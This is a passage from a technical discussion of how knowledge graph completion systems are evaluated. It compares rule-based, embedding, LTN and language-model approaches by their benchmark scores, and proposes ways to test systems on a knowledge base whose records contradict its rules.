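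Correct types are a weak requirement, though. "b is a friend of g" has the right types but contradicts the records. In the family-relationship experiment by Delplanque and colleagues described earlier, CompGCN ranked answers well but broke strict rules far more often than UniKER. A model can therefore do very well on types and badly on rules, although these two results come from different graphs. Checking predictions against a full set of rules is stricter, and the results can also be used in training. Hubert and colleagues describe a method by Jain and colleagues that uses a reasoning program to find predictions that contradict the graph's definitions, then retrains the model on them.

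### Completion with and without rules

Researchers can measure what rules contribute by training the same system with and without them and testing both versions on hidden facts. Abboud and colleagues did this with BoxE and rules about sports, and the rules improved the ranking of missing facts. Larger studies mostly compare a system that uses only rules with one that uses only embeddings. In the tests by Akrami and colleagues, learned rules did best on FB15k, where the test facts were redundant. There the rule learner AMIE had an MRR of 0.797, about the same as TuckER's 0.79. AMIE fell behind on the replacement graph, with 0.308 to TuckER's 0.355, and on WN18RR, with 0.357 to RotatE's 0.476.

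The choice of measure can also change which system ranks higher. On the usual measures, RNNLogic, which learns rules, always beats RotatE. *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (2025) argues that those measures don't account for how strictly they penalise a near miss or how much they favour popular entities. For example, a system can do well on questions about nationality by often answering "United States". According to Gul and Bhat's summary, the usual measures overestimate RNNLogic, and RotatE holds up better when popular entities count for less.

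For LTN, the closest comparison at a moderate scale is the test on living things by Bianchi and colleagues, who gave LTN 22 rules and the ordinary network none. Averaging the published F1 scores for animals, fungi, mammals, plants and bacteria gives the following:

| Test facts | LTN with rules | Network without rules |
|---|---|---|
| About things that also appear in the training facts | 0.83 | 0.82 |
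| Including things that don't | 0.80 | 0.72 |

LTN's advantage in the second row may come from its rules or from its use of a separate network for each category. Nobody ran LTN with the same networks but without the rules to distinguish between these explanations.

The same problem affects *Open-World Knowledge Graph Completion with Linguistic Noise*, a more recent study by Riva, Ferrara and Montanelli (2026). They turned each triple into a short text, such as "Polar bear is a mammal", and used a small language model to compute vectors for the entities. An LTN with one network per relation then predicted whether the triple was true. They wrote the rules by hand, for example that mammals are animals and that if an hour has minutes as parts, a minute doesn't have hours as parts. They tested the system on Bianchi's living things, where 70% of the test entities were new to it, and on part of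 WN18RR, where 62% were new.

They compared it with ConMask, an older neural network, and with GPT-5-mini, a commercial language model that received only the sentence and the triple. They also added words that express doubt, such as "maybe" or "probably", to see whether the answers would change. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, shows the F1 score for always answering "true", calculated from the numbers of true and false test statements.

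| Test | LTN | ConMask | GPT-5-mini | Always "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| WordNet | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| WordNet, with words of doubt | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The results seem less promising than Riva and colleagues suggest. They mainly cite the fact that words of doubt lowered GPT-5-mini's score on WordNet and not LTN's, but on living things the same words lowered LTN's score from 0.64 to 0.52 and GPT-5-mini's only from 0.83 to 0.80. They don't say which F1 score they used. If it is the usual one for true statements, LTN did worse than always answering "true" on both plain tests, and only matched that baseline where it beat GPT-5-mini. It is also debatable whether GPT-5-mini was wrong to reject "Villa maybe has hypernym house", and Riva and colleagues don't claim that it was. They included no run without the rules, so we can't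 tell whether the rules helped. Any difference from ConMask could equally come from the language model's vectors or the separate networks.

### Language models and recent scores

Systems that use language models now have the highest scores on the standard graphs. *Beyond Prefixes* (2025) describes one that gives a language model access to relevant parts of the graph through an attention mechanism. The system had an MRR of 0.621 on WN18RR and 0.488 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.593 and 0.469 for the best competitors in the same study. In 2020, Akrami and colleagues reported 0.476 for RotatE on WN18RR and 0.355 for TuckER on FB15k-237.

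Part of this improvement may come from a new form of leakage. WordNet and Freebase are public, and so is much of the text that describes the same facts, so a language model may have learned a hidden fact during training. Removing inverse relations from the graph doesn't prevent this. A fairer test would use facts that became known only after the model's training ended, or invented facts such as those about the fourteen people.

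*Learning Chain Of Thoughts Prompts for Predicting Entities, Relations, and even Literals* (2026) describes several ways to use language models for completion. Some systems train the model further on triples written as text, some combine the model's vectors with embeddings of the graph, and others turn each query into a multiple-choice question. Most of them predict missing entities on benchmarks whose entities all appear in the training data. Real graphs can be harder to complete. Gul and Bhat cite a study by Habiburahman and colleagues in which models tuned on FB15k-237 and WN18RR performed quite differently on a company's own data, which was sparser and more uneven.

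In *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Moon (2026) tested six models on six graphs and found that the usual measures can overestimate or underestimate a model, depending on what the user cares about. Moon's alternative, PROBE, lets the user set how strictly to penalise lower ranks and how much weight to give rare entities. Gul and Bhat object that users need expert knowledge to choose these settings and still end up with several scores to reconcile. Neither Moon's proposal nor Gul and Bhat's deals with contradictions between facts and rules.

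### Testing on a contradictory knowledge base

The standard test assumes that the recorded facts are true. If a hidden fact is wrong, a system scores well for restoring the error and loses marks for correcting it. The tester therefore needs to compare predictions with a better source than the knowledge base, such as a second check of the medical records. The rules can't serve as that source either, though the 2016 experiment used them to judge the predictions about i and n.

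Scores should also distinguish between hidden statements according to how the remaining facts and rules bear on them:

| Hidden statement | Support in the knowledge base | What a correct answer is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| b is a friend of a | A recorded fact and a rule without known exceptions | Applying the rule |
| i has cancer | A recorded fact and a rule that some records break | Judging how far to trust the rule |
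| k has cancer | None | Useful similarities, or luck |

Classical deduction can't sort statements into these groups when the knowledge base contradicts itself, because every statement follows from a contradiction. The tester could instead use default rules, or check which statements hold in every repair of the knowledge base. A single average score would let a system that only applies symmetry look good at all three tasks, which is essentially what happened with FB15k.

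A test on the first group's eight cancer records can settle little, and a real test would need far more people. Suppose a tester hides the records one at a time. A system that predicts cancer for every smoker and for nobody else is right six times out of eight, about a, e and the four non-smokers. A system that never predicts cancer is also right six times. Squared errors allow a finer comparison. They add up to 2 for both of these systems, and to 1 for a forecaster who gives each smoker a 50% risk and everyone else 0%. But the forecaster took the 50% from the same records that the test hides. Estimating each smoker's risk from the other three smokers gives 1/3 for a and e and 2/3 for f and g, which raises the total to 1.78.

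Besides measuring accuracy, the tester should count the violations of each rule, excluding instances whose premise is false, and compare that count with the one for the recorded facts, as Delplanque and colleagues do. A system that leaves no violations of the cancer rule in the first group has either changed the records or ignored them.

For the same reason, the tester should list every recorded fact whose value fell substantially, with its old and new values. Rounding would have restored every recorded fact in the 2016 experiment, whereas the staged training by Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez probably reversed at least one. The staged training still looks better if only the scores for the cancer rule are compared.

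Such a list shows what the system changed but not whether it should have. To find that out, the tester has to know which records are wrong, which would be possible with an artificial knowledge base like the family tree of Yang and colleagues. The tester could start from the complete facts, add some people who are exceptions to a rule, and then falsify some other records. The exceptions and the errors would need to differ in some recorded feature, because otherwise no system could tell them apart, just as nothing in the smokers example shows whether f is an exception or an error. The tester could then count how many false records the system corrected and how many true exceptions it changed.
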